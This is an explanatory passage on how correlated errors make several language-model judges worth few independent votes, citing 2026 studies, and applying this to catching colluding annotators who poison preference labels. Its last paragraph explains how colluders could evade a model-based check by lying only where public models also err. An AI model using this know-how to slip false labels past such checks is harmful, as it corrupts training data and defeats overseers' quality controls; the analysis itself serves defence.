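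Several language models are worth much less than the same number of independent voters, because they tend to be wrong about the same things. If the errors of every pair of voters have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ votes varies as much as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many voters the developer adds, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

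Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine models from seven families. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the correlation was 0.44, so the nine models were worth 1.99 independent votes. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the sixth to ninth models together added only 0.22 of a vote. All nine agreed on about a third of the items in that task and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

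More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. On the sentence task, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority. On the preference pairs, both scored 92.7%, while the best single model scored 95.5%. Panels of ten people on the sentence tasks were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models, though Kohli had to estimate this range from pooled answers instead of tracking individuals.

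Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent votes. At that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the models averaged 71% accuracy, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

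Using models from different companies doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three versions of Google's Gemini did. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of votes more. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones increased it from 1.88 to 3.83 on RewardBench, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A high effective number of votes therefore doesn't guarantee the best answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the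 voting method.

For this defence, a language model may be more useful for deciding where to send human votes than for replacing them. Suppose each of the 1,000 flagged comparisons gets one vote from a human and one from a model that is right 92% of the time, and the developer asks four more people only when the two votes differ. If honest annotators never err, the model's vote differs from 92 of the colluders' 100 false answers and 72 of the 900 honest ones. Checking these 164 comparisons takes 656 extra human votes and leaves about 13 false labels. Giving every flagged comparison five human votes takes 4,000 extra votes and leaves about nine. If the model is right only 71% of the time, as on the safety pairs, checking the disagreements takes about 1,330 extra votes and leaves about 34 false labels.

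Colluders could get around this by testing the comparisons on public models first and lying only where the models also prefer the wrong response, so their lies would never trigger a check. At 92% accuracy, they could lie on about eight of the 1,000 comparisons. A second model would catch fewer than half of those lies because it makes so many of the same errors as the first. The developer could catch some of the rest by sending more people a random sample of the comparisons where the model and the annotator agree.
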